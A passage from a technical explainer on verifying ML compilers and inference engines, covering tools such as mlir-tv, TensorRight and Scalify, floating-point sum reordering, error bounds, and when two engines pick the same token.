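Alive2 unrolls loops only up to a fixed number of iterations, so it misses errors that appear later. It found 29 of 36 known bugs picked at random, and one of those it missed required about 65,000 iterations. Large programs are also hard to validate. When LLVM compiled the database SQLite, Alive2 examined about 12,200 pairs of functions. It proved 2,314 correct, flagged 38 and timed out on 2,102, while 7,543 used features it didn't support. A certificate's reliability also depends on the solver and the definition of the language. While developing Alive2, the team found six bugs in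 the solver Z3 that could make it return a wrong answer.

Five years before Alive2, Menendez, Nagarakatte and Gupta used a solver in *Alive-FP* to check LLVM's floating-point rewrite rules, testing each rule for all programs to which it applies. They translated 104 rules that were supposed to preserve every bit and found that seven were wrong. One of the seven again mixed up positive and negative zero. They left out the rules that reorder sums, which LLVM applies only if the programmer permits a loss of accuracy. Those rules don't meet Alive-FP's bit-for-bit standard, so it would report them as incorrect.

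### How mlir-tv represents numbers

Neural network compilers routinely reorder sums, so a validator that rejects every reordering would be little use. Bit-exact floating-point arithmetic is also slow to reason about, because the solver has to represent the adder's logic bit by bit. mlir-tv avoids both problems by leaving most of the arithmetic undefined.

If a compiler replaces a + b with b + a, the source and target together involve at most four different numbers: a, b and the two results. Four labels would therefore be enough to describe a counterexample if the rewrite were wrong, so two bits per number suffice in principle, compared with 32 in float32. In practice, mlir-tv adds structure to the labels so that it can recognise signs, infinities and "not a number" and tell which of two numbers is larger.

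Addition becomes an unspecified function, which is a table that the solver can fill in however it likes. If no table leads to a counterexample, the rewrite is correct for every possible definition of addition, including the one in bfloat16 hardware. For a + b and b + a, however, the solver could simply fill in different results for the two orders. mlir-tv prevents this by defining

x + y = g(x, y) AND g(y, x),

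where g is unspecified and AND combines the two results bit by bit. Swapping x and y now changes nothing, whatever g is. Real floating-point addition is commutative too, so this restriction excludes nothing that matters. Extra rules cover special cases, such as that adding anything to "not a number" gives "not a number".

If two tensors differ, they differ in at least one entry. When all operations work entry by entry, mlir-tv can therefore check a single arbitrary position, and a tensor with a million entries needs no more labels than a single number. Loops are easier to check than in C because MLIR's tensor loops list which entries each iteration reads and writes. The tool can use this to write a formula for each output entry without searching for a relation like r = g × i + 3.

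### How mlir-tv compares sums

For a sum over a whole list, mlir-tv uses another unspecified function, sum(A). To allow reordering, it needs a rule that two lists with the same entries have the same sum, whatever their order. Comparing the lists entry by entry in every possible order would take too long, so mlir-tv compares hashes. Let f assign an arbitrary small whole number to each value, and define the hash of a list as

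F(A) = the sum of f(x) over all entries x of A.

The lists (256, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 256) both have the hash f(256) + 2f(1), whatever f is. The list (256, 1, 2) has the hash f(256) + f(1) + f(2). If f(1) is 1 and f(256) and f(2) are 0, the first two lists have the hash 2 and the third has the hash 1. In general, two lists have equal hashes for every f exactly when one is a rearrangement of the other. mlir-tv therefore adds the condition that two sums can differ only if some f gives their lists different hashes. The hash uses integer addition, which solvers handle well, and in the developers' tests the running time hardly depended on the size of the tensor.

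A second rule covers sums inside sums. It sets f(sum(A)) equal to F(A), so a partial sum has the combined hash of its entries. In the running example,

F(256, sum(1, 1)) = f(256) + 2f(1) = F(sum(256, 1), 1).

mlir-tv therefore treats 256 + (1 + 1) and (256 + 1) + 1 as equal, although bfloat16 gives 258 and 256. Unlike the rule for swapping two numbers, the rules for sums are false for real hardware. The developers assume that some arithmetic exists in which they hold. They considered defining a reordered sum as a free choice between several results, as in the refinement formula, but rejected this because it makes the solver's task much more expensive. An option switches mlir-tv to exact IEEE 754 arithmetic, and it also turns off the reordering rules, which would contradict that standard.

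### Adding detail only when a proof fails

An unspecified function can cause false alarms, because the solver may find a counterexample that relies on an addition table no real machine has. When a check fails or times out, mlir-tv tries again with more detail:

- At first, a dot product (the sum of products that gives one entry of a matrix multiplication) is a single unspecified function. This is enough if the compiler only moved data between registers and memory.
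- If that fails, mlir-tv defines the dot product as a sum of products. It can then match a matrix multiplication with the loop that replaced it. Conversions between number formats also get a more detailed definition.
- If that fails too, it writes out sums of short lists as separate additions, so that sum(1, 2) becomes 1 + 2.

Even then, without its IEEE 754 option, mlir-tv generally cannot confirm that a compiler was right to replace 1 + 2 with 3, because an unspecified addition need not give 3.

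In 57 small tests that the developers wrote, the simplified arithmetic was 13.6 times as fast on average as exact IEEE 754 arithmetic.

### What mlir-tv proved

The developers ran mlir-tv on MLIR's unit tests, which contain 2,467 pairs of functions before and after a transformation. It validated 433 pairs, timed out on eight and failed on eight. It probably couldn't check most of the others because it supported only about 100 operations. Where a tensor's size was unknown, the developers capped it at 100, so mlir-tv could have missed errors that occur only with larger tensors.

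None of the 433 proofs needed the reordering rules for sums, so they don't depend on the false assumption. But they also give no evidence about the transformations that matter most here. The developers knew that some transformations need those rules, but they didn't cover any of those transformations.

The failures exposed real mistakes. MLIR simplified x + (+0) to x, the same error Alive2 had found in LLVM, and MLIR's developers fixed it after the report. Some translations of neural-network operations started a sum at +0, so a sum of only −0s gave +0 instead of −0. Other translations mishandled "not a number" and −∞.

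The tool also revealed that parts of MLIR had no consistent meaning. One operation fills a block of memory with a value, and MLIR's documentation didn't specify what happens if the block is read-only. One transformation was correct only if filling a read-only block was allowed, and another only if it was undefined behaviour, so they couldn't both be correct. The developers had to raise such questions with the LLVM community before they could judge either transformation.

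For a more realistic test, mlir-tv's developers compiled a text classifier and two image classifiers, SqueezeNet and MobileNet, through seven transformations. They split the programs into functions of about ten instructions each so that the solver could finish in reasonable time. All seven transformations passed for the text classifier, but the last two failed for the image classifiers because they involved unsupported operations. The developers also had to make mlir-tv treat certain +0 values as −0, because the known mistake with starting values would otherwise have made the first transformation fail.

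These models are tiny next to a language model, though the size of the weights is probably not the main obstacle, since the number of instructions matters more than the number of entries. The tool's limited coverage is a larger gap. It checks early, hardware-independent transformations, such as turning tensor operations into loops and assigning them memory, but not the later steps that determine how a GPU splits a sum among its threads.

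### Later validators

Wang, Xie and colleagues extended the approach to more MLIR dialects in *A Systematic Translation Validation Framework for MLIR-Based Compilers* (2024). They found bugs in open-source compilers and validated two designs for deep-learning accelerators.

Each of these tools needed its own formal definition of the operations, because MLIR had no standard way to define their meaning. *First-Class Verification Dialects for MLIR* (Fehr, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposed that developers define a dialect's meaning by lowering it to logical formulas, with the same tools they use for compilation. Several verification tools can then use the same definition. MLIR has since adopted the paper's dialect for writing these formulas.

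Fehr and colleagues generated 443,106 small programs and 100,000 larger random ones and validated three MLIR passes on them. They found five miscompilations, all since fixed. In one, a pass replaced the expression "if p then x else y" for truth values with a combination of AND, OR and XOR. When p is false, the original ignores x, but the replacement still reads it, so if x is poison, the result becomes poison too. The definitions cover all 26 integer operations in MLIR's arithmetic dialect but none of its floating-point operations, so they do not yet apply to the matrix products of a language model.

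*Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks compilation down to machine code for 64-bit Arm processors, which run most phones. The tool translates the machine code back into LLVM's IR, then uses Alive2 to compare it with the original. It has found 45 new bugs. In one, the source replaced a single entry in a list of 16 bytes. The compiled code wrote the new byte at the requested position without checking that the position was below 16, so it could overwrite unrelated memory. When the position is out of range, LLVM's definition allows the resulting list to be useless, but it doesn't allow the code to write outside the list.

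Berger and colleagues needed a formal definition of the processor's instructions for this, and Arm publishes one in machine-readable form. A validator for GPU kernels would need such a definition for GPU instructions, including how parallel threads combine their results.

PyTorch's compiler has a debugging option also called translation validation, but its scope is much narrower. When PyTorch compiles a model, it records conditions on the shapes of the inputs, for example that the batch size is at least 2, and reuses the compiled code only when those conditions hold. It simplifies the conditions algebraically, which can introduce mistakes. With the option on, the Z3 solver checks that the simplified conditions still imply the original ones. This can catch a case where PyTorch would run compiled code on a shape it doesn't fit, but it doesn't check the numbers inside the tensors.

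### Two certified engines can disagree

Suppose two engines shared a source program and a validator could follow each compilation all the way to the GPU. Suppose also that the source, like StableHLO, lets an implementation group the terms of a sum in any way. The source then allows both 256 and 258 as the sum of 256, 1 and 1 in bfloat16.

Engine A adds from the left and returns 256, while engine B adds the ones first and returns 258. The source can return either result, so the solver finds no counterexample in either check. Both engines get a valid certificate, although their results differ on the same input.

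Let S(I) be the set of results that the source allows on input I. The certificates prove that A(I) and B(I) both belong to S(I). They guarantee that A(I) = B(I) only when S(I) has a single member.

If machine code refines an IR program and that program refines the source, the machine code refines the source, so a validator can check a long compilation one pass at a time. But A and B are separate translations of the same source, and neither is a translation of the other. Neither has any choices left, so if a validator compared them directly, refinement would require them to be equal, and the solver would return 256, 1 and 1 as a counterexample.

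Two certified engines could differ by a factor of two when summing the same numbers. Suppose the numbers are 256 followed by 256 ones. In bfloat16, adding from the left gives 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 each time, while adding the ones first gives 256 + 256 = 512. Both groupings are legal. Engines usually keep the running total in float32, which makes such extreme cases much rarer, but the result can still depend on the grouping in any format that rounds.

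Ordinary programming languages have had this problem for decades. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives an example from C. The language's 1999 standard lets a compiler calculate intermediate results with extra precision but requires it to round them when the program stores them in a variable. GCC sometimes skipped that rounding. If a program computed 0.012 + 1.0 twice and stored both results, they could be unequal because one had 64 bits and the other 80. Skipping the rounding was a bug, but using extra precision within an expression was not, so two correct C compilers could return different results for the same formula.

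mlir-tv's definition of a sum leads to a different outcome. It does not allow a set of results but assumes a single result that is independent of the order. Two certificates under that definition do imply that A and B are equal. But they are equal in an arithmetic that neither engine uses, and on real hardware they still return 256 and 258. This is close to what the earlier list of notions of sameness called equality in exact arithmetic.

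Certificates of refinement are still useful for properties that hold for every allowed result. Leroy makes this point about CompCert, where a safety property proved for the source also holds for the compiled code. In the question about Janet's ducks, the logit of "9" is the sum of 256, 1 and 1. If the logit of "8" is 250, then "9" wins with either bracketing, and every engine that refines the source writes 9. If the logit of "8" is 256, as before, the certificates no longer determine the token. To conclude from two certificates that the tokens are identical, someone would have to prove that, at every step of the reply, the top-two margin is wide enough for every result the source allows to give the same token.

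### What a stricter source would cost

The alternative is to change the source so that it allows only one result. The table compares four definitions of a sum, using a dot product with 4,096 terms to show what each one requires.

| The source requires | Two certified engines | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any bracketing | May disagree | None |
| Any bracketing, but always the same one within an engine | May disagree, but each repeats its own result | The engine cannot change the order to suit the batch |
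| Addition from left to right | Agree on the sum | 4,095 additions, each waiting for the one before |
| One fixed tree of pairwise additions | Agree on the sum | 12 rounds of parallel additions, but every engine must use this tree |

LLVM's IR already makes a distinction like the one between the first two rows. Lopes and colleagues explain that an undefined value in LLVM can be different each time the program reads it, so adding such a value to itself can give an odd number. The "freeze" instruction picks one value and keeps it, so adding the frozen value to itself always gives an even number. A source with the second rule would likewise fix the order of a sum once, which would exclude the batch-size effect that Thinking Machines measured. Two engines could still disagree, because each could fix a different order.

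Adding from left to right makes the result unique, but it wastes most of a GPU, which is fast because thousands of threads add at the same time. An engine could still compute many dot products in parallel, but it could no longer split a single long one among its threads. A fixed tree allows this splitting, but the best way to split a sum depends on the GPU, the shape of the matrices and the batch size, and engine developers compete on choosing it well. One tree for everyone would be slower than the best choice on at least some hardware.

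A stricter source would not necessarily make proofs harder. If the source and the target add the same numbers in the same order, a validator can leave addition unspecified, since equal inputs give equal results under any definition. A validator would need exact arithmetic only to justify a change in the order, and the stricter source would forbid most such changes. The main drawbacks of strictness are therefore slower execution and kernels that developers have to rewrite.

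Fixing the order of sums is also not enough, because many processors can multiply and add in one instruction that rounds only once, at the end. In bfloat16, 1.0078125 × 1.0078125 rounds to 1.015625, so subtracting 1.015625 gives 0. The combined instruction subtracts from the exact product instead and gives about 0.00006. A source that allows only one result has to specify which method to use wherever a multiplication meets an addition. It also has to specify the format of every intermediate result and the exact bits of functions such as the exponential, which processors approximate in different ways. Every engine would have to follow all these rules, even in hand-written attention kernels, which use their own order of operations for speed.

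## Proofs in exact arithmetic and bounds on rounding error

Engines would run slower if they had to follow every rounding step in a source program, so most verification tools for neural networks ignore rounding. They prove that two programs compute the same formula in exact arithmetic, which rules out mistakes such as a swapped row or a missing addition. The rounding error needs a separate bound. If that bound is small enough compared with the gap between the two highest logits, both programs choose the same token.

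### Proving a rewrite rule for every tensor

The compiler XLA makes programs faster by replacing parts of them according to rewrite rules. For example, when a program adds zeros to the front of a tensor in two steps, one rule merges the two steps into a single step. XLA's algebraic simplifier has 175 rules, which the developers have checked only with unit tests. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves such rules correct for tensors with any number of dimensions, each of any size.

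Testing a rule on a few cases is not enough, because it can hold for lists and fail for matrices. In one example, the left side of the rule keeps the first half of a tensor along each dimension, while the right side keeps every second entry. Both sides then set an entry to zero if all its indices, counted from 0, are at least 1. Given the list (5, 6, 7, 8), the left side keeps (5, 6) and the right side keeps (5, 7), so both return (5, 0). In a 4 × 4 matrix, however, the top row has row index 0, so none of its entries are set to zero. The left side returns that row's first and second entries, and the right side returns its first and third.

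TensorRight handles tensors of any size by treating a tensor as an unspecified function from positions to values. Handling any number of dimensions is harder, because a solver can't check infinitely many cases one by one. TensorRight therefore calculates a number of dimensions beyond which no new kind of failure can appear.

In the rule about zeros, whether an output entry is a zero or an original value depends on two conditions: whether its position lies beyond the second block of zeros, and whether it lies beyond both blocks. Each condition must hold in every dimension. A true condition therefore stays true whichever dimensions are removed, and a false one stays false as long as one dimension in which it fails is kept. If the rule failed for a tensor with five dimensions, two of them would be enough to reproduce the failure, so a proof for one and two dimensions covers all higher numbers.

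For other rules, the bound is the number of conditions plus n(n − 1)/2 for each tensor that the rule reads at n different positions. The extra term counts pairs of positions, since the two positions in each pair must stay different after dimensions are removed, and keeping one dimension is enough to separate them.

TensorRight's language can express 121 of the 175 rules. The tool proved 115 of them, 108 in under a second each. It can't handle the 29 rules that involve operations such as reshaping, and it proved only one of ten rules with functions such as exponentials and powers.

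Arora and colleagues report no incorrect rules, but found some that were stricter than necessary. One rule merges padding into a convolution, a sliding weighted sum, but not if the padding puts zeros between the entries. XLA's developers wrote in a code comment that they "cowardly refuse to think about" this case. TensorRight proved a more general rule that covers it.

Such a proof covers every use of a rule, not just the single compilation that translation validation checks. But Arora and colleagues had to rewrite the rules in their own language, so XLA's code could still contain a mistake that their version doesn't.

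The proofs also leave out rounding. Tensors contain truth values, integers or real numbers. Two sums count as equal if their terms can be paired one to one so that the terms in each pair are equal. For example, 256 + 1 + 1 equals 1 + 1 + 256, as it does in mlir-tv. For most rules with sums, the user suggests the pairing and the solver checks it.

A guarantee that ignores rounding can be false for the program that runs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) constructs cases in which floating-point error invalidates the guarantees of two verifiers that model networks with real numbers.

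### Splitting a model across chips

Many large language models don't fit on one chip, so serving software divides their matrices among several and combines the partial results. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Scalify, a tool that checks whether the divided model computes the same formula as the computational graph for a single device.

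Suppose one entry of a matrix product is the sum of the products 256, 0, 1 and 1. One chip adds the first two and another adds the last two. A step called all-reduce then adds the two partial sums and gives both chips the total. Scalify tracks which part of each tensor is on which chip and labels the two chips' results as partial sums. The all-reduce removes that label. If a programmer forgets the all-reduce, the label remains and the two graphs don't match.

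Scalify compares the graphs using an e-graph, a data structure that groups all known equivalent forms of an expression. Rewrite rules add more forms, and Scalify merges groups when it finds that they are equal. If the outputs of both graphs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent.

Zulkifli and colleagues checked five models from the Llama-3.1 and Mixtral families, each split across 32 cores of Amazon's Trainium chips. Checking the largest, the 126-layer Llama-3.1-405B, took 2 minutes and 37 seconds on an ordinary six-core processor. The tool is fast because it reuses its results for layers with the same structure and tensor size doesn't affect the graph. Zulkifli and colleagues report that TrainVerify, a similar tool that relies on an SMT solver, needs days for Llama-3.1-405B.

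Scalify detected 17 of 19 known bugs that the researchers reproduced. One of them shows why such faults can escape ordinary tests. If a batch contained requests A and B with two tokens each, the chip stored the tokens in the order A1, B1, A2, B2. The faulty code read this list as if all of A's tokens came first, so it assigned A1 and B1 to request A. The tensor had the expected shape, so the program raised no error. If the batch contained only one request, the code read the tokens in the correct order.

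Scalify also found five new bugs in Amazon's frameworks. Three involved how tensors were laid out or split, one involved the order of operations, and one involved inconsistent precision that the compiler introduced. It missed two of the 19 known bugs because they arose outside the graph. One of those was in the code that slices the KV cache, where the engine keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens.

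Scalify compares formulas and number formats, but not rounded values. In the example with two chips, adding the four products from left to right in bfloat16 gives 256. The two chips get partial sums of 256 and 2, which add up to 258. Scalify would accept splitting the sum this way even though the results differ. Zulkifli and colleagues therefore say that if a verified model still performs badly, numerical errors and faulty hardware remain possible causes.

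### Checking code for accelerators

Two tools from 2026 work closer to the hardware. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, Bolt, which checks the step where a compiler hands an operation to a specialised chip. Bolt compares the compiler's version of the operation with a formal model of what the chip does.

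This is difficult because accelerators store tensors in unusual arrangements and run many nested loops. A user first rewrites the compiler's version so that its loops match the chip's, then specifies which locations in the chip's memory correspond to which tensor entries. An SMT solver proves that this correspondence holds throughout and that the outputs agree.

Gaonkar and colleagues verified several operations on two open-source accelerators. The most complex, which multiplied matrices and then added a bias, had 29 loops nested up to seven deep. The tensors on the compiler's side contain real numbers. Each proof also applies only to particular tensor sizes, because the solver handles multiplication of unknown sizes poorly.

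Kothari, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Axon*, use a solver to generate fast code for Trainium instead of looking for bugs in existing code. One of Axon's rewrites concerns the normalisation step that precedes many matrix multiplications in a language model. For a row of inputs x, a column of weights w and a normalising factor r, it uses the identity

(r × x) · w = r × (x · w).

The chip can then calculate r and the product x · w at the same time. In tests on 20 operations and combinations of operations, Axon's code ran up to 19 times as fast as code from Amazon's compiler.

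The identity fails in bfloat16. Let one weight be 1.5 and all others zero, and let r and the matching input both be 1.0078125. On the left, r times the input rounds to 1.015625, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.5234375. On the right, the input times 1.5 rounds to 1.515625, and multiplying by r gives 1.53125 after rounding. A proof that the two sides are equal therefore has to assume some idealised arithmetic.

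### How Claude lost its most likely token

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explains how three bugs made its Claude models give worse answers for several weeks. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third involved XLA and how Claude chose tokens on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

The models calculated token probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's vector processor is built for float32, so by default XLA may run some operations in float32 to save time. Two operations that should have identified the same token as most likely could therefore run at different precisions and identify different ones. The most likely token then sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates.

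In a made-up example, one operation computes the highest probability as 0.501 in float32. Another keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it reads the probabilities in bfloat16, where 0.501 rounds to 0.5, so it discards the most likely token.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token occasionally went missing at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a different fault.

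To save time, the code used an approximate version of top-k, which finds the k most likely tokens. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. But on TPUs its output was occasionally entirely wrong, depending on the batch size and the model's configuration, while the same code worked correctly on CPUs. Its behaviour on TPUs also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

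Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it affected some requests to two other models. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The engineers switched to an exact top-k and moved more operations to float32.

A proof of refinement would not have caught the precision mismatch, because XLA's settings allowed it. A proof using real numbers would also have missed it, because converting between formats does not change a real number. Scalify checks for inconsistent formats, so it might have flagged the mismatch if it had compared the graphs after XLA changed the precision. The most direct approach would be to prove that the most likely token remains a candidate under every choice of precision that XLA may make.

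The top-k fault is different because finding the largest numbers requires only comparisons, without rounding. A proof in exact arithmetic could have caught it, but only if the proof covered the program down to the TPU's instructions. TensorRight's proofs stop well above that level. A tool like Bolt would need a formal model of the TPU, and someone would have to pick one of the affected batch sizes. The definition of "approximate" would also have to require that the most likely token is always included, or the wrong results might be allowed.

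A test would have taken much less work than either proof. Engineers could give the top-k operation many lists of probabilities at every batch size in use and check that it always returns the largest ones. Since the fault depended on neighbouring operations, the test should run inside the complete compiled program. Comparing the logits of two engines would have missed the fault, because it occurred after the model had calculated them.

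### How a GPU adds a few numbers

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifying a floating-point network requires knowing the order of all its operations. Nvidia doesn't publish that information for its GPUs. Their tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction, do most of a language model's arithmetic, and Nvidia's documentation calls their accumulation order and rounding "unspecified".

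Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, worked out how the tensor cores behave in three generations of GPUs (Volta, Turing and Ampere). They described several possible designs as formulas and used a solver to find inputs on which the designs would give different results. Then they ran those inputs on real GPUs to see which design matched.

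On Volta and Turing, a tensor core adds four products and one earlier total as follows:

1. It multiplies the float16 inputs exactly.
2. It shifts the five numbers so that their binary digits line up with those of the largest, and drops any digits that no longer fit.
3. It adds what is left. The order makes no difference at this point, because no further digits are lost.
4. It converts the total to float32 and cuts off any extra digits.

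Ampere adds eight products at a time and keeps one more digit in the second step, which is enough to change a result. Suppose the products are 1, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴, and all other terms are zero. According to the model, Volta drops both small numbers and returns 1, while Ampere keeps them and returns the exact answer, 1 + 2⁻²³. The difference is only about 0.0000001, but no choice of order on Volta would remove it. For longer sums, a GPU combines many such steps, and their order again affects the result.

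These formal models provide part of what a translation validator for GPU code would need. Researchers can also use them to correct mistaken beliefs about algorithms. Valpey and colleagues compared two methods for getting more accurate results from tensor cores and found inputs on which the newer method, designed to be more accurate, was less accurate than the older one.

Exact reasoning about bits quickly becomes slow, though. For Volta and Turing, a solver took just over a minute to find inputs showing that the adder needs three extra digits to hold its total. The corresponding question for Ampere involves 17 inputs, and two solvers failed to answer it within six hours. A dot product in a language model has thousands of inputs, so a bound on its error is more practical than an exact description.

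### Worst-case bounds and measured tolerances

Rounding a number to the nearest available value changes it by at most a fixed fraction u of its size. In bfloat16, u is 1/256, and in float32 it is about 0.00000006. If a computer adds n numbers x(i) one after another, the error of the result is at most

γ × Σ|x(i)|, where γ = ku / (1 − ku) and k = n − 1.

Summing 256, 1 and 1 in bfloat16 takes two additions, so γ is 2/254. The bound is 258 × 2/254, or about 2.03. Adding from the left gives an error of 2, just under the bound.

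The worst-case bound γ becomes too pessimistic for longer sums. With 4,096 terms in float32, γ is about 0.00024. It covers the case where every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction, but real errors partly cancel. If they behave like independent random errors, a bound of about 4u√k holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. This bound is about 0.000015, or 16 times smaller. If the running total is in bfloat16, the worst-case formula gives no bound from 256 additions onward, because ku reaches 1.

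In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) calculate such bounds for each operator of a neural network while it runs. They don't carry the bounds from one operator to the next because they consider this impractical for deep networks. The TAO system checks whether a company that runs a model on its own hardware has used the agreed model. Anyone who repeats the company's calculation and gets a sufficiently different result can start a dispute. The two sides then compare smaller and smaller parts of the network until they find one operator on which they disagree. For the language model Qwen3-8B, this takes 13 steps if they split the network in two each time.

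Besides the theoretical bounds, TAO uses measured tolerances. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU and recorded how much each operator's results differed between GPUs. The model's owner publishes tolerances based on the largest differences, with a safety factor of three. For Qwen3-8B, the measured errors were mostly between 0.000001 and 0.00001, while the theoretical bounds were mostly between 0.001 and 0.01.

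To test whether the limits are strict enough, the researchers simulated a dishonest company that slightly changed the operators' outputs, always within the limits, to make the model choose a particular wrong token (the target). The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The ranges cover five groups of target tokens, from those with logits closest to the original token's to those furthest away.

| Limit for each operator | Successful attacks | Average reduction of the target's gap in failed attacks |
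|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 6.4–12.6% | 18.9–21.2 |
| Probabilistic bound | 0.6–2.4% | 7.31–8.35 |
| Measured tolerance | 0% | 0.77–0.87 |
| Measured tolerance, loosened threefold | 0% | 2.05–2.26 |

A program can therefore stay within the worst-case bound at every operator and still produce a different token. The measured tolerances worked much better, and none of 1,000 honest runs led to a dispute.

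These results don't show that the measured tolerances guarantee the same token. The attackers' targets came from the whole vocabulary, and even those in the closest group were typically about 18 logits behind the original token. The runner-up can be much closer. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the margin between them was ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125. A shift of 0.77 would easily reverse them. Ordinary rounding errors aren't chosen to add up, as an attacker's changes are, so they should have a much smaller effect. But Yao and colleagues ran the models in float32, and the 16-bit formats that engines normally use produce larger errors.

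TAO also requires both sides to run the same graph. If one engine merges several operators into one kernel and another doesn't, some intermediate results have no counterpart to compare with. A tolerance measured on four GPUs and 50 inputs might also be too small for a fifth GPU or another input.

### When two engines must choose the same token

Suppose someone does have a reliable bound ε on how much any logit can differ between two engines. Let a be the token with the highest logit on the first engine and b any other token. Write z for the logits on the first engine and z′ for those on the second. In the worst case, a's logit falls by ε and b's rises by ε, so

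z′(a) − z′(b) ≥ (z(a) − ε) − (z(b) + ε) = z(a) − z(b) − 2ε.

The difference z(a) − z(b) is at least the top-two margin. If that margin exceeds 2ε, the right side is positive for every b, so greedy decoding picks a on both engines.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the first engine gives "9" a logit of 20.5 and "8" a logit of 20.2. The second engine then gives "9" at least 20.4 and "8" at most 20.3, so both engines write 9. If the first engine instead gave "8" a logit of 20.4, the second could give 20.5 to "8" and 20.4 to "9", and would then write 8 where the first wrote 9.

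The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An engine that added 5 to every logit would have an ε of 5, yet it would always choose the same token. If ε bounds each engine's distance from the exact result, the two engines can be 2ε apart, and a margin measured on one of them has to exceed 4ε. The condition also assumes that both engines choose the token with the highest logit, which Anthropic's code on TPUs sometimes failed to do.

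The margin between "know" and "have" is about 0.125, so ε would have to be less than about 0.0625. If the logits are between 16 and 32, rounding only the final values to bfloat16 can change each by 0.0625, so no bound that includes this rounding step can guarantee the token.

### From one token to a whole reply

If the margin exceeds 2ε at the first step, both engines add the same token to the same prompt, so they have the same input at the second step. The argument repeats at each later step, so the two replies are identical if the margin exceeds 2ε at every step.

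An evaluator can check this with a single run. The engine records the margin between the top two candidates for each token, and if the smallest margin in the reply exceeds 2ε, the other engine must produce the same reply. Unlike a compiler proof, this check covers only the replies the evaluator has checked. It also depends on ε. The worst-case bounds for language models are too loose to be useful, and with a measured ε, the result is a well-supported prediction instead of a proof.

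When the condition fails at some steps, the tokens may still agree, so the question becomes how likely a difference is. If each token has an independent probability p of being different, n tokens all match with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Chance of a different token at each step | 100 tokens match | 1,000 tokens match | 10,000 tokens match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
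| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Two engines that agree on 99.9% of tokens will therefore usually produce different texts in a 1,000-token reply, and almost always in a 10,000-token one. For a 99% chance that all 10,000 tokens match, the chance of a difference at each step must be about one in a million.

The risk varies between tokens. Most tokens in a maths solution may be nearly certain, while a few are close calls. This variation alone has little effect on the chance that the whole reply matches. If 990 of 1,000 tokens can't change and the other ten each have a 10% chance of changing, the average risk is still 0.1% per token, and the whole reply matches with a probability of 35%, compared with 37% when every token has the same risk.

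Differences between prompts matter more. Suppose half of the prompts have no chance of a difference and the other half have a 0.2% chance at each step. The average is again 0.1%, but about 57% of 1,000-token replies now match. At 10,000 tokens, about half still match, compared with 0.0045% if the risk were the same for all prompts. The average rate of changed tokens alone therefore cannot predict the text divergence, the share of prompts on which two runs produce different text.

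## Experiments on batches, kernels, caches and GPUs within one engine

An inference engine can give different replies to the same prompt even with the same model, settings and software version. Several groups have measured how often this happens by changing a single condition within one engine, such as the batch size or the attention kernel. Their results matter for comparisons between engines, because replies from two engines usually can't match more closely than replies from separate runs of each engine do.

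### Four ways to regroup a sum

Suppose a GPU adds eight products, 256 followed by seven ones, and keeps every intermediate total in bfloat16. The exact sum is 263. One core adding from left to right gets 256, because rounding removes each 1. If two cores take four products each, their partial sums are 256 and 4, which add to 260. With four cores, the partial sums are 256, 2, 2 and 2, which add to 262. With the usual float32 totals, the differences are far smaller but arise in the same way.

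Batch size changes how additions are grouped because it changes how much work the library can divide among cores. With many requests in a batch, a matrix multiplication has many rows, and the library can give each core its own block of results and keep every sum on one core. With few requests, there may be fewer blocks than cores. Thinking Machines gives the example of a 1,024 × 1,024 result divided into 128 × 128 blocks. That makes 64 blocks, too few to occupy a modern GPU, so the library may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums. In the example with eight products, going from a large batch to a small one could change the result from 256 to 260. For small batches, the library may also pick a different tensor-core instruction, which can add in another order.

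In attention, each token draws on the tokens before it through a weighted average, so the sums get longer as the text grows. While an engine generates a reply, it handles only one new token per request at a time, and often the only way to keep the GPU busy is to split the sum over the earlier tokens among its cores. With 1,000 earlier tokens, each core gets 250 if the engine splits the sum into four parts and 125 if it splits it into eight. The number of parts depends on how much other work the GPU has, so the other requests in the batch affect how this sum is split too.

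Prefix caching can shift the boundaries between the parts, because some attention kernels process cached and new tokens separately, in blocks of fixed size. In an example from Thinking Machines with blocks of 32, 80 cached tokens take three blocks and 48 new ones take two. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fill exactly four. Summing the eight products in blocks of four gives 260 when the cache is empty. If the first two products come from the cache, the blocks are (256, 1), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1), and the total is 262. Processing a long prompt in several chunks can cause the same shift.

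Splitting a model across GPUs also regroups its sums, as in the earlier example with two chips. The eight products would sum to 260 on two GPUs and 262 on four. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) traces differences in output between GPU counts to the order of reductions within and across GPUs, and notes that they occur even under greedy decoding.

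### Other users' requests as a hidden input

Many people instead attribute the variation to GPU threads, which run by the thousands and finish in an unpredictable order, changing the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order to thread scheduling, and Thinking Machines quotes their paper as an example of an explanation that misses the main cause.

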